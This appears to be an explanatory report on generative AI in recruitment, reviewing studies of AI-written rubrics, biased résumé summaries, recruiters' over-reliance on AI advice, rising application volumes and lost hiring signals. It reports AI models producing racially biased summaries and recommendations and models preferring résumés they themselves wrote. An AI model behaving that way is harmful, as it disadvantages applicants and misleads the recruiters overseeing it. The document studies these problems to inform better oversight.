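Recruiters used templates long before chatbots, and anyone who reuses last year's job description also reuses its mistakes. Interviewers who go by instinct apply criteria that nobody has written down. It is therefore fairer to compare an AI-generated rubric with what the recruiter would have used otherwise, which is often very little, than with an ideal rubric.

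AI drafts had some clear advantages in Wiles and Horton's experiment. The median job post grew from 56 words to 88, mainly because posts that would have been very short became longer. Employers from outside the main English-speaking countries received about 1.8 more applications per post than the control group's 14.7, perhaps because the drafts hid their difficulties with English. However, applicants were six percentage points less likely to accept these employers' offers.

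A generated rubric also helps interviewers apply the same criteria to every candidate, which is much of the point of a structured interview. It can also be easier to correct than an instinct, because the criteria are written down. The recruitment director could point to item seven on the page, but would have had no written item to delete if an interviewer had marked candidates down because of a private belief that salespeople should play golf.

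However, AI drafts differ from templates in ways that make their errors harder to find. A recruiter who wonders why an old job description requires a degree can ask the person who wrote it. If a model added the requirement, there may be no reason to find. Recruiters also expect to adapt a template that looks old. But a draft based on this morning's call contains the head of sales's own phrases, so a requirement she never mentioned may look as though it came from her too. Nobody appears to have tested whether recruiters check such drafts less carefully, but if they do, that would help explain why nobody removed item seven.

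Many employers also use the same few models, so a flawed pattern in one model's writing can appear in thousands of job descriptions at once, rather than in one company's as with a bad template. The increased similarity among posts in the marketplace is a small sign of this.

The objection is right that framing is older than AI and that a generated rubric can be better than none. But that gives an employer little reason to use a rubric without reading it. A rubric holds every candidate to the same criteria, including any wrong ones, unless the head of sales corrects it to match her own. She could reduce the risk in a few minutes by writing down the three things she cares about most, with rough weights, before she sees the draft.

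### Why the usual bias tests do not fit

Employers commonly test a hiring tool for discrimination by comparing how often it selects people from different groups. If a screening tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. US guidelines treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign.

This test needs a decision about each applicant, which a rubric doesn't provide. The same rubric applies to everyone, and the AI may write it before anyone has applied. Its effects appear only after people have interviewed applicants and scored their answers. If the company then hires too few women, it can't easily tell whether the rubric, the interviewers or the applicant pool was responsible. Surati and colleagues raise this as an unsolved problem for rubrics and interview questions, and laws that focus on automated decisions face the same problem.

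A summary describes one applicant but is not a decision, so testers have to choose some property of the text to compare, and they may choose one that misses the bias. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) show how this can happen in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*. They generated 250 résumés for a social worker, gave each one White, Black, Asian and Hispanic names, and had five small models summarise them. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much of a reference summary's wording appears in another text.

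On that measure, all five models treated the four groups almost equally, and Llama-2-7B had the best average score, so an employer could have chosen it and reported that it was fair. But when another AI model acted as the hiring manager and read Llama's summaries, it invited White applicants at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic applicants. The gap shrank considerably when Llama wrote its summaries without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, so the summaries were probably the main source of the bias.

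The model Qwen-2 summarized the same résumé under two names, "John Harris" and "Diego Hernandez". John's summary named two previous jobs and described his work with homeless people, while Diego's left out the job titles and referred more vaguely to underserved populations. Diego's summary got the better ROUGE score, but the simulated manager interviewed only John. Zollo and colleagues recommend comparing summaries on several properties that matter for the particular job, such as length, tone and evidence of reliability. Their simulation used small models and no human managers, so the size of the gap means little for today's employers, but it shows that a summary can score well on a standard measure and still put an applicant at a disadvantage.

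Comparing groups can also miss harm to individual applicants. When the AI judges in the study by Nghiem and colleagues saw only the evaluative sentence, no racial or gender group did consistently better, so an ordinary audit would have found nothing wrong. Individual applicants could still gain or lose points because of their names. These gains and losses cancel out in a group's average, but a loss could still keep someone off the shortlist.

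The evidence on interview questions is weaker. Beatty, Masanthia and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Hidden Bias in AI*, tested their own company's recruitment tool, which produces candidate reports with tailored questions. They generated 960 reports with four models and used one of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to grade the bias. By Claude's count, removing personal details from the résumés reduced total bias by 28%, but two other automated detectors found slightly more bias than before. Some of Claude's grades seem unreliable. The published examples list the same sentence as both clear and possible gender bias, and Claude counted as age bias a statement that a recent graduate lacked the seven years' experience a job required. Even a reliable grader of this kind would assess only the questions in the report, so it could not detect a missing one, such as the question that the recruiting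 manager almost forgot.

Employers can test for instability more easily. Nghiem and colleagues found that in 72% to 88% of cases where changing the name greatly altered the evaluative sentence, running the model again with the same name also altered it greatly. Employers can therefore find many of the summaries that a person should check by generating each one more than once. A recruiter could test a rubric in the same way, by generating it five times and applying each version to the scores from a previous round of hiring. If the top candidate changes, the head of sales needs to set the weights herself. Repetition won't reveal requirements that the model adds every time, so someone who knows the job has to look for them.

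## Whether recruiters correct AI recommendations

Experiments suggest that recruiters don't reliably reject bad AI recommendations. If they did, a biased or inaccurate screening tool would do little harm. Recommendations should be easier to correct than rubrics, which affect hiring decisions only indirectly, because a recruiter can compare the recommended choice with the application. Professionals often overrule AI, so obedience alone doesn't explain their mistakes, but they reject a lot of good advice along with the bad.

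### Over-reliance and justified trust

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that the person should have rejected or corrected. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove over-reliance. If a screening tool is right about 95 of 100 applicants and the recruiter agrees with it 95 times, she may have caught all five of its mistakes, or she may have accepted all five and rejected five correct recommendations.

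Whether a recruiter should have rejected a recommendation depends on what she could have known. If she misses a lie that no reasonable check would have caught, she was unlucky rather than over-reliant. Her trust is justified when the tool is reliable enough for the case at hand, given how well she would judge it herself and how much effort a check would take. In *Better Together*, for example, finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés, so a recruiter would have been right to give those interview reports a lot of weight.

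People can also trust a tool too little. Researchers call a general reluctance to follow algorithms, even good ones, algorithm aversion.

To measure either mistake, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong, and employers rarely know this about their own applicants. Experimenters therefore plant a bias in the advice or use applicants whose ability they have already measured.

### An experiment with racially biased advice

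Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, deliberately introduced bias into AI hiring recommendations. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. The jobs were either high-paid and high-status, such as sales engineer, or low-paid and low-status, such as usher.

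Four of the five candidates were qualified. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. ChatGPT wrote their work histories, and the researchers used ratings from 40 other people to pick the four most similar for each job. The candidates' names and their memberships of student and ethnic associations indicated their race, and all the names were men's. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision in which a participant chose him. In the remaining decisions, participants picked three of the four qualified candidates, so they had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other.

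The researchers simulated the AI's advice by showing a green tick or a red cross beside each candidate. Participants made their first decision without AI. They then made three more in random order, one with neutral advice (a tick for one candidate from each group), one with moderately biased advice and one with severely biased advice (ticks for both candidates from one group and neither from the other). The researchers based the size of the moderate bias on a test of three real language models, which mostly preferred White candidates. They also reversed its direction for some participants.

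| AI's advice | Chance of favouring White candidates, high-status jobs | Chance of favouring White candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately in favour of non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Non-White candidates only | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured White candidates about as often as it did, with no statistically significant difference. They resisted severe bias slightly, but it still shifted their choices by around 40 percentage points when they were selecting candidates for high-status jobs.

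Participants who afterwards rated the AI's advice as poor were still about 45 points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates. Among those who said the advice had not been important to them, severe bias against the usual stereotype moved choices by 49 points on average, while severe bias that matched the stereotype moved them by only 4. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people are more alert to a familiar kind of bias. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than the main result. But they are a reason for caution about the recruiters who told Surati and colleagues that AI has little influence on their decisions, because people can follow a recommendation they sincerely think is unimportant.

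### Did participants use the AI to break ties?

*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) appeared on TechRepublic, a technology news site. The 90% figure appears to come from this experiment. If so, the headline is wrong. Most participants were not recruiters, since anyone in the United States who spoke fluent English could take part. And 90% is the chance that participants favoured White candidates for a high-status job when the AI's advice was most extreme, not the share of recommendations they followed.

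Responses did not differ detectably with participants' experience of hiring or managing people. This is weak evidence that the result applies to recruiters, because participants chose from only three levels of experience, from none to a great deal. The most common answer, "a small amount", could describe someone who had hired one assistant.

A bigger problem is that the résumés were matched. Each participant had four about equally good candidates and had to drop one. Apart from race, the ticks and crosses were almost the only thing that set the candidates apart, so using them as a tie-breaker didn't lower the quality of the selection. Participants also had little chance to notice the bias, because each of them saw only one severely biased set of recommendations. An AI that gave ticks to two of the four at random would split them along racial lines a third of the time.

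This makes the participants' behaviour more reasonable, but the result can still be harmful. Real shortlists also include candidates who are hard to separate, and a biased tool can decide among them every time. Each choice would look defensible on its own, even if the employer ended up interviewing far more people from one group. A human reviewer who sees one vacancy at a time would struggle to prevent this.

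The experiment doesn't show whether people would follow an AI that recommended a clearly worse candidate, because the simulated AI never recommended the unqualified one. Testing this would require an experiment in which the candidates differ in quality and the researcher knows who is better.

### Why a better AI could lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, ran such an experiment with professional recruiters. The AI was an older, non-generative kind that predicts a score. He began with a mathematical model of when a recruiter bothers to check.

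In the model, each candidate is either good or bad, and an AI with precision *a* gives each one a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores have probability density *a·s^(a−1)*, and bad candidates' scores have density *a·(1−s)^(a−1)*. When *a* is 1, every score is equally likely for both groups, so the score doesn't help distinguish them. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores move towards 1 and bad candidates' scores towards 0.

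The recruiter uses the score to work out how likely the candidate is to be good. If *p* is the share of good candidates among all applicants, Bayes' rule gives:

P(good | *s*) = *p·s^(a−1)* / [*p·s^(a−1)* + (1−*p*)·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1)]

She can then decide on the score alone or examine the application. Examining it takes effort, which lowers her utility by *C*, but by assumption it always reveals the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1 to her, examining the application gives her 1 − *C* for certain, while following the score gives her, on average, the probability that the score is right. She therefore examines the application only if the probability that the candidate is good is between *C* and 1 − *C*. With *C* = 0.2, she examines candidates whose probability is between 20% and 80% and follows the AI on the rest.

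A more precise AI puts fewer candidates in this doubtful middle. The recruiter examines fewer applications, so she misses some mistakes that she would have caught with a worse tool. Dell'Acqua proves that precision can make joint decisions worse before it makes them better. If half the applicants are good and *C* = 0.2, his formulas give these figures:

| AI precision (*a*) | AI right on its own | Applications the recruiter examines | Wrong decisions by recruiter and AI together |
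|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 88% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Errors triple between the first row and the third, although the AI has become much better.

In this model, the recruiter's trust in the AI is justified from her own point of view. If she assigns a loss of 1 to a mistake and 0.2 to an examination, her average loss per application falls from 0.16 at *a* = 2 to 0.12 at *a* = 2.5, even though she makes slightly more mistakes. Her employer may call this over-reliance, because a bad hire harms the company more than it harms her.

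In the model, a better AI can make joint decisions worse, but whether it does depends on the cost of effort, *C*. When *C* = 0.1, switching from a tool that is right 75% of the time to one that is right 85% of the time raises joint errors from 1.0% to 1.6%. When *C* = 0.3, the same switch lowers them from 9.0% to 7.1%. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification and expects the basic tension to remain without it. In his experiment, however, recruiters working without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

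### Recruiters who were told how good their AI was

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from an online freelance platform. All had at least a year's experience, and they charged about $40 an hour on average. Each received 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test as part of an international survey of adult skills, so he could check every decision against a test score. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

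He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, a tool that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the correct answer. They knew how accurate their tool was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision, and only the other 32 counted. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 162.

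| Tool | Tool right on its own | Recruiters right | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Lower-quality AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Higher-quality AI | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the higher-quality AI made recruiters less attentive and less accurate than the lower-quality one, but the evidence on accuracy is thin. The two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They differed more on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but that result was borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls).

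The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group, though they did not click on significantly more of its sections. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI took about as long as those with no AI. The lower-quality AI may therefore have made recruiters more attentive, rather than the higher-quality AI making them less so.

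In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Collins notes that the higher-quality AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, compared with about 74% when recruiters used it. Popular accounts leave out this comparison. He concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. He also quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, but recruiters with the AI were actually right slightly more often.

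Collins doubts that the difference between the two tools would replicate, partly because their descriptions differed in more than the percentages. Recruiters read that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". It is therefore unclear whether they responded to the stated accuracy or to the wording. If they responded to the wording, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it more cautiously. Collins is more confident about the results for time and effort.

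His comparison changes what we can conclude from the experiment about over-reliance. Joint accuracy rises when a recruiter corrects the tool's mistake and falls when she rejects a correct recommendation. Since joint accuracy ended up almost 11 points below that of the higher-quality tool, recruiters must have rejected correct advice in at least about 11 of every 100 cases. Those with the perfect tool knew it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they went against it in about 15% of cases. This algorithm aversion cost them part of their bonus.

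However, some of the recruiters with the higher-quality AI may also have accepted mistakes that they could have caught. The same recruiter can rely too much on the AI in some cases and be averse to its advice in others. A recruiter who rejects advice more or less at random will accept some wrong recommendations and reject some correct ones. Telling her to trust the AI less would only replace the first kind of mistake with the second, so she needs to be able to tell which recommendations are wrong.

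Experience may help with that. Recruiters who said they had considerable experience gained about three points in accuracy from the lower-quality AI, while the others gained almost nothing. Dell'Acqua infers that experts are more likely to add something useful when they depart from the AI's advice. That would support the premise that oversight needs skill, but the difference between the two groups is small compared with the margins of error. More experienced recruiters also gained less from the perfect tool, apparently because they insisted on their own judgement when they had nothing to add.

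### Professionals who mostly ignored the AI

In a larger experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany who make hiring or lending decisions for a living, half from human resources and half from banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or to lend to.

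The applicants were real people who had completed a task beforehand. Job applicants had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Loan applicants had received money to invest and decided how much to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had added up more sets or repaid more money.

One group of professionals decided without AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had contributed to it. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

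The professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, so the warning does not seem to have made them more selective.

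The discriminatory AI still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. A tool that changes only a few choices in a hundred can have this effect if it pushes them all in the same direction.

This may explain why two summaries of the project by the Commission's EU Policy Lab seem to disagree. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) warned that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Both can be true because the professionals ignored most of the advice without singling out the discriminatory part.

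The professionals followed the AI much less than the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, perhaps partly because of their profession and partly because of the study design. The applicants in each pair differed in age, education, income and interview score, so the professionals had other grounds for choosing and did not need the AI to break a tie. Their AI also gave a set of plus and minus signs, which are easier to dispute than a tick or a cross. The professionals had also stated their own preferences before they saw any applicants. There is probably no single rate of over-reliance for all recruiters.

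Both experiments showed participants the advice whether or not they wanted it, but recruiters at work often have a choice. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, recruiters decide for each job whether to consult AI recommendations. If recruiters mostly consult a tool about jobs they don't know well, they will rely on it where they are least able to spot its mistakes. An experiment that shows everyone the same advice can't measure this effect.

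### What might help recruiters catch mistakes

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that make a person think before accepting a recommendation. For example, a recruiter might have to record her own judgement before seeing the AI's. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) cites a 2021 study, *To trust or to think*. According to its title, cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. The study concerns AI-assisted decisions in general, so its finding may not fully apply to recruiters.

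If the recruiter at the software company spends two minutes judging each of 300 applications before looking at the AI's ratings, she needs ten hours and the AI saves her no reading. But she could do this for a random 30 in one hour, then reread the ones on which she and the AI disagree. She would learn something about the AI's mistakes and also about her own. Checking for her own mistakes is important because people who have committed themselves to a view may defend it, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study already rejected too much good advice.

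Employers can also require recruiters to give reasons for their decisions. If recruiters have to do this only when they disagree with the AI, agreeing becomes quicker, and the rule encourages the over-reliance it was supposed to prevent. It would be better to ask for a reason either way, and to require that it refer to something in the application. None of the hiring experiments above tested this.

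Explanations from the AI are a popular remedy for over-reliance, but the evidence is mixed. In a review of earlier research, Wilson and colleagues report that explanations can reduce over-reliance, depending on their type, and are more valuable when the task is difficult. Gaudeul and colleagues gave their participants both explanations and a warning, but the discriminatory AI still changed their choices. Because everyone with an AI saw explanations, the experiment can't show whether the effect would have been larger without them.

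Wilson and colleagues tested a different remedy, the implicit association test, which many employers already use in training on unconscious bias. For about five minutes, a person sorts words and faces, or words and surnames, into categories as fast as possible. The test measures how much faster they are when, for instance, White people share a key with words like "competent" than when Black people do. Some participants took the test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards.

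Participants who took the test before choosing candidates made less stereotyped choices. Their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13 percentage points higher for high-status jobs, and their preference for Asian candidates was about 13 points lower for low-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no comparison between two individual conditions was. The pattern also involved job type and task order, not the AI's advice, so it is weak evidence that the test helps people resist a biased AI in particular. The test may just have made participants think about race or guess what the study was about. Even if the 13-point differences are real, they are small compared with the 40 points by which severely biased advice shifted choices.

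Dell'Acqua proposes stronger incentives, more engaging tasks, and AI designed to keep people attentive even if it is less accurate. Deliberately giving recruiters a less accurate tool seems hard to justify given his results, since the more accurate tool performed best when nobody interfered with it.

Feedback looks more promising. In follow-up interviews, the professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they rarely learn whether their decisions, or the AI's, turned out to be right, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. In hiring, this feedback will always be incomplete, because employers can see how the people they hired perform but not how the people they rejected would have performed.

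Bias is easier to monitor because it leaves a pattern in the recommendations themselves. Wilson and colleagues cite a study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), which found that people rely less on AI recommendations once they notice bias in them. A recruiter has little chance of noticing bias in a single shortlist, but she would have a much better chance if the employer showed her a tally of whom the tool had recommended over its last 50 vacancies.

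## Why recruiters use AI even when they doubt it

Many recruiters suspect their tools make mistakes. In a 2026 survey by the software vendor Greenhouse, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people, according to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates*. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that generative AI is only sometimes helpful, "but I find myself doing it" all the time.

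### Choice, instruction and necessity

Surati and colleagues conclude that recruiters often had little say in whether to adopt AI. The interviews support this better for some participants than for others. Asking what would happen if a recruiter stopped using the tool helps show how much choice she had. If she chose it freely, she would lose only its benefits. If her employer told her to use it, she would have to explain herself to a manager. If she has no workable alternative, she would fall so far behind that good candidates would go elsewhere, even if her manager didn't mind.

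The consultancy West Monroe was unusually careful in adopting an AI sourcing bot from Gem, IT Brew reports. It first spent six months comparing the bot's results with its own manual selection. The bot missed people whom the human reviewers preferred, so West Monroe worked with Gem to adjust it. The firm now runs similar tests twice a year.

Recruiters described more casual choices to Surati and colleagues. A talent acquisition specialist turns to AI when she feels "a little stuck" and thinks she probably uses it more than she realises. Others had noticed colleagues closing cases faster. The recruiter who uses her office's AI tool as a filter said it would save her a lot of time if she could work out how to use it ethically. Using a chatbot when stuck is closer to a habit than to something a recruiter is forced to do, although comparison with colleagues does put pressure on those whose employers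 count placements.

Other participants' companies had told them to use AI. A senior recruiter with 15 years of experience said that one of her company's goals for the next year was to use AI to be more productive, and that a leader had asked every department to look for more uses. A department could make progress on that request by using more AI, even if it didn't fill jobs any faster. Another senior recruiter said, "The company is asking us to use it". Companies often give such instructions because they fear competitors. The director whose team builds ideal profiles with AI said of companies that don't use it, "you're gonna die".

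Pressure to use AI can also come from co-workers. A chief executive in the study said a co-worker had asked when the company's ChatGPT account would go live, because "we need it", and she had replied, "do you?"

Some recruiters also refuse AI for particular tasks. The specialist who doesn't trust AI for screening still uses it to summarise her interviews, while the one who wants no AI in interviews uses it for other work. Their employers evidently leave them some choice. A recruiter in her first year couldn't think of a task she shouldn't give to AI, though she was sure there was one.

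The clearest example of recruiters needing AI comes from outside the study. Erin Bortz, who manages recruiting at the cybersecurity company Huntress, told IT Brew that she gets between 600 and more than 2,000 applications per role. She said a good candidate may have accepted another offer if she takes two weeks to reply. At two minutes each, 2,000 applications would take one person about 67 hours to read. Huntress could instead close the advertisement after 300 applications, but this would favor the fastest applicants, who now often use AI to apply.

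### More applications for the same jobs

Applicants and recruiters each use AI partly because the other side does. As applying takes less effort, recruiters receive more applications and filter them automatically. Applicants then tailor their materials to the filter, and recruiters can tell less from the polished results about the people who wrote them.

People who have to write every application themselves tend to skip jobs they won't get. The specialist who wants no AI in interviews thinks AI has removed this restraint, and asked why a salesperson would apply to be a content editor. Daniel Chait, the chief executive of Greenhouse, says job seekers can pay about $20 for a tool that automatically applies to jobs on his platform. He calls the result an "AI doom loop" (Royle, 2026, *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform*).

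Most counts of applications come from vendors that sell software for handling them. Greenhouse counted about 242 applications per opening in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2017, when US unemployment was similar. Its competitor Ashby counts about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, since one-click application buttons also make applying easier, and applications per hire rise when employers hire fewer people.

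The latest vendor data suggest that application volume has stopped growing, at least for now. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) covers 161.8 million applications to 9,473 US companies from January to August 2026. Applications stayed flat over those months while hires rose by 27.7%, so applications per hire fell from 249 to 199. Of every 1,000 applications, 32 led to a first interview and five to a hire.

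The smallest companies in the data received 474 applications per hire, compared with 171 at the largest. Yet in SHRM's survey, small employers were much less likely than large ones to use AI in HR. The two sources define company size differently, but the contrast suggests that application volume alone doesn't explain which employers adopt AI.

Better evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for short jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on the site between January 2021 and July 2024. The average job attracted 28.9 applications before ChatGPT's release and 62.7 afterwards. Employers posted almost as many jobs per month as before and filled nearly the same share of them, so each application was less than half as likely to succeed. More of the increase came from additional freelancers than from each one applying more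 often. AI may have drawn some of them in by making it easier to apply, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that.

If applications for the account manager job rise from 300 to 600 and there are still ten interview slots, the recruiter has a stronger reason to let software do the first sort. Applicants then have a reason to write for the software. The recruiter with the filter said that applicants give an AI tool their résumé and the job description and tell it to make the résumé fit the description.

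Using AI to write a résumé seems to help applicants when the employer screens with the same model. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common and had several models produce their own versions. Most of the models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The gap was especially large in sales. Employers can reduce this preference by telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or by combining its assessment with those of other models.

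Even when every applicant uses AI, the choice of model still matters, though less. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of those models score the letters out of 10. The highest-rated model's letters scored 0.45 points above average when the evaluators saw only the letter, but the largest advantage was 0.12 points when they also saw the CV. Even so, in the worst pairing of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. Letters from small models that people can run free on a laptop scored lowest.

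### What a tailored application used to show

Economists call an action a signal if it reveals something about a person because it is harder for some people than for others. A letter that discussed the software company's largest customers once showed that the applicant had read the advertisement and thought the job worth an hour's work. Someone applying for 200 jobs would hardly have had time to write such a letter for each.

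Galdin and Silbert tested whether applications on Freelancer.com worked this way. They had an AI model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely it engaged with the particular job. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent more time on a proposal usually scored higher and were more likely to complete the job successfully if they got it. By the study's estimates, one extra point improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $9. By 2024, a point was equivalent to a price cut of only about $3. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, freelancers who spent less time tended to score higher, and a high score no longer predicted that the freelancer would do the job well.

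Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market before ChatGPT as if proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These widely quoted figures are estimates of how much could be lost rather than measurements of what has happened.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened after the same site launched its writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the freelancer fell by 52%. It fell further among experienced employers. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell who had used AI.

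By contrast, an earlier experiment found that algorithmic writing help led to more hires, with no evidence that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired. van Inwegen and Munyikwa (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied nearly half a million jobseekers, some of whom received this help. The results are compatible if clear writing and tailoring inform employers in different ways. Clearer writing makes it easier for an employer to see what someone can do, while tailoring was informative mainly because it took effort. Galdin and Silbert found that, before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring but not detectably for general writing quality.

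The evidence of a lost signal is therefore strongest for cover letters, and it comes mainly from short freelance jobs, where employers can see each person's ratings. A résumé also lists jobs and degrees, which an employer can check. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, add a theoretical reason for letters to lose value. In their model, the problem is that some applicants can polish their materials more easily than others, and an employer can't distinguish ability from skill at polishing. As these differences grow, the best policy approaches hiring on credentials and work history alone. An employer that still requires letters at that point makes applicants do work that hardly affects whom it hires. HIIG notes that some companies have stopped expecting cover letters.

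### A game that both sides may lose

A simple game shows why neither applicants nor recruiters stop using AI. Suppose applicants choose whether to apply with AI, and the recruiter chooses whether to filter applications with it. Higher numbers are better.

| | Recruiter reads applications herself | Recruiter filters with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicants write their own** | Applicants 3, recruiter 3 | Applicants 1, recruiter 4 |
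| **Applicants use AI** | Applicants 4, recruiter 1 | Applicants 2, recruiter 2 |

Applicants do better with AI whether the recruiter reads applications herself (4 rather than 3) or filters them with AI (2 rather than 1). The recruiter also does better with AI, whatever the applicants do. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides use AI and get 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had used it.

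All eight payoffs in the table are assumptions, but only their order matters, and there is evidence for part of that order. The simulations by Xu and colleagues suggest that applicants gain from using AI when software screens them. The evidence for a gain is weaker when people read the applications. Cui and colleagues found that access to the writing tool raised a freelancer's chance of hearing from an employer by about 5%, but the result was not robust. For the recruiter, the assumption is that the time she saves is worth more to her than the good candidates the filter screens out.

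The most doubtful assumption is that both sides end up worse off. In the simulation by Galdin and Silbert, freelancers lost about 4% of their gains from the market, while employers gained slightly because wages fell. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages after the tool's launch. According to Axios, about 49% of hiring managers say that using AI in hiring has improved candidate quality. If the recruiter's payoff when both use AI were 3.5 instead of 2, she would have no reason to regret the change. Her payoff depends partly on how many hours she loses to poor applications.

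The table also represents all applicants as one player, which makes the problem look easier to solve than it is. A recruiter can't make an agreement with thousands of strangers, and one applicant who gives up AI doesn't noticeably reduce the recruiter's workload. A more practical remedy is to give applicants a reason to be selective again. Greenhouse lets job seekers mark one job a month as their "dream job", and Chait told Royle that employers hire these applicants at about five times the usual rate. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and applicants probably mark jobs that suit them, so the label may account for little of the difference.

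### Gut instinct and culture fit

Recruiters who no longer trust what applicants write need other evidence. On Freelancer.com, employers turned to reputation after the writing tool appeared, and the correlation between an applicant's reputation and being contacted rose by 22%. Reputation is harder to fake, but relying on it makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. *Four Years of GenAI* (2026) reports that interviews are moving towards live tasks in which candidates explain what they are doing. Only 27% of the hiring professionals surveyed were confident that their methods could identify genuine skill.

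Many of the recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues fell back on what they called "gut instinct" or "vibe checks". Some had become suspicious of good résumés. One recruiter with two years' experience treats words in bold as a "yellow flag" that a bot may have written the résumé. The recruiter with the filter said when she sees a perfect candidate, she now looks closely at the person's experience.

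Investigating further is sensible, but rejecting people for seeming to use AI is not. Someone who has managed large customers at a rival software company for six years will look perfect for the account manager job without any help from AI. And if 80 of 100 applicants use AI, including eight of the best ten, a recruiter who could spot and reject all 80 would lose those eight, and the remaining 20 would be no better on average than the original 100.

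Her suspicion is also hard to reconcile with her trust in the filter, which may rely on the same résumés she has learned to distrust. The senior recruiter who spoke of vibe checks also relies on her agent's approvals.

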